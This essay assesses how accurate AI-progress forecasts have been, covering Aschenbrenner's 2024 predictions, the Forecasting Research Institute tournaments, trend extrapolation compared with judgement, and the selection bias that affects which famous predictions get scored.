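In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published "Situational Awareness", an essay that extrapolated effective compute. He expected computing power to add about half an order of magnitude each year and better algorithms to add another half, for a combined tenfold increase each year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. He called it "strikingly plausible" that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

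A public scorecard published two years after the essay sorted eight of its main predictions into four groups.

| Verdict in mid-2026 | Predictions |
| --- | --- |
| On track | Growth in effective compute; investment approaching a trillion dollars; AI outperforming college graduates at knowledge work |
| Wrong | Open-source models falling far behind |
| Open | AI doing an AI researcher's work by 2027; a US government project to build such AI |
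| Too early | An intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029; superintelligence in the 2030s |

The inputs grew roughly as Aschenbrenner had predicted. In a 2025 audit, Nathan Delisle found individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below his trend line, a gap equal to six months of growth at the predicted rate. Investment grew faster than Aschenbrenner had expected.

Whether the prediction about knowledge work for 2025 or 2026 holds depends on how well benchmark scores reflect performance in jobs. The supporting evidence is mostly test scores, such as about 83% on a benchmark of professional tasks. Hong found that in November even the two models at the top of the ECI didn't meet Epoch's standard for an employee. By that standard, the predicted progress looks late.

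Aschenbrenner's error about open-source models came from an assumption unrelated to the compute trend. He expected companies to keep their algorithms secret, which would give the United States a lasting lead, but in mid-2026 the best open Chinese models were three to six months behind the best closed ones. A narrower version of his claim, that the very best models would stay closed, is still true.

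In the scorecard, revenue was well behind Aschenbrenner's sketch of about $100 billion a year. That assessment was out of date within weeks if OpenAI and Anthropic are counted together, since Todd puts their combined revenue at $100 billion by July.

### Extrapolation and judgement

A 2022 tournament allows a more direct comparison of the two methods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 169 experts and superforecasters on the 38 of 172 questions that have known answers. Individual forecasters failed to beat either a rule that extrapolated the current trend or one that predicted no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat trend extrapolation.

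This was partly because many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on these. Forecasters underestimated progress on the AI questions. Across three benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%.

The same participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so they didn't underestimate all new technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million tonnes from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

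Extrapolation had a similar advantage in the 2025 and 2026 results, but only if the forecaster used a recent trend. The median forecast for Cybench would have been better if more people had extended the trend. For the 2026 time horizon, Cotra's upward adjustment improved on the trend since 2019, but the trend since 2023, which gave 37 hours, would have done better. The trend since 2024 gave 92 hours and now looks too fast, so forecasters still need judgement to choose which trend to extend.

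### Reacting to a few months of data

Forecasters who overreact to news often have to reverse their revisions, while those who underreact keep revising in the same direction. Greenblatt reversed his August 2025 revision about seven months later, and Cotra's increase from 24 hours to more than 100 may also have gone too far. In contrast, Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project moved their dates earlier three times in 2026.

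Opinion about AI progress swung more than the measurements did. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin describes preparing a video on why experts had come to expect advanced AI later, but the mood reversed before he published it. The programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and called them a powerful alien tool two months later. Meanwhile, the ECI had been rising at roughly the same fast rate since September 2024, and GPT-5, which many people considered a failure, was on trend.

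Extrapolating a short trend can produce large errors, as Anthropic's revenue shows. In the five and a half months to May 2026, its annualised revenue grew at a rate equivalent to 85-fold a year. Wiblin calculated, as a reason for caution, that revenue growing at this rate would equal world GDP in early 2028. The same rate would have taken revenue from $47 billion in May to about $207 billion in September. Todd puts the September figure at around $65 billion, about a third of the extrapolated value.

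Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel changed their views much less. They rated the likely importance of AI by 2040 on a ten-point scale in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, and the average rose by 0.20 points among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. The panel's time-horizon forecasts predicted growth that was too slow and dates that were too late, so its members probably reacted too little to the data, while many people who follow AI closely reacted too much.

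### Which forecasts people choose to score

The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades what it considers the eleven loudest public predictions about AI. By September it had settled five. Only one had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four had predicted faster progress than occurred, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

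This seems to contradict Todd's finding that almost everyone expected too little. But predictions often become famous because they are extreme, so a list of famous ones will contain more extreme errors than a survey that asks everyone the same question. The Ledger also counts a prediction as missed whether it comes true a year late or never. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. By mid-2026 Anthropic was reporting that Claude wrote 80% of the company's code. That is only one company, but Amodei's prediction was much closer than Geoffrey Hinton's expectation that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

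Choosing famous sceptics gives the opposite impression. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* checked the predictions of a widely cited critic of the AI industry. In November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that big technology companies no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue had risen by 16% in 2023 and rose by 22% in both 2024 and 2025, so extending the existing trend would have given a better forecast.

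The timing of a score also biases the results. A prediction that something will happen by 2025 fails if it hasn't happened when that year ends. If the prediction is that it won't happen until 2054, it can be proved wrong at any time before then but can't be proved right for decades. Early scoring can therefore find forecasts that were too optimistic or too pessimistic, but it can't yet confirm the long-range forecasts that are correct. The researchers' date for a major mathematical result was badly wrong, but their late dates for other achievements may still turn out to be right.

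The AI Digest avoided most of this selection by asking many people the same questions in advance. Its volunteers were not typical, because they followed AI closely and mostly expected fast progress. Even so, their revenue forecast was low, and a more sceptical group would probably have guessed even lower.

### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

Accuracy in forecasting benchmarks is weak evidence of accuracy about distant milestones. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. People can agree about next year's scores but disagree about how much those scores matter. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of existential risk this century, from AI or other causes.

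The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it does, the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, so the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The panel's low forecasts for 2026 are some reason to suspect that these dates are too late, but they don't show by how much, because the panel may be right that the remaining obstacles have little to do with time horizons.

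Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. She wrote in March that, for the first time, she saw no solid trend that ruled this out. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. If the year ends without full automation, as Cotra thought most likely, that will be little evidence of whether 10% was a better estimate than 2%.

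Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6%. It gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but said the prediction should have been defined more precisely and accompanied by intermediate predictions. Without those intermediate predictions, nobody could measure how far the forecast was ahead of events until its date had almost arrived.
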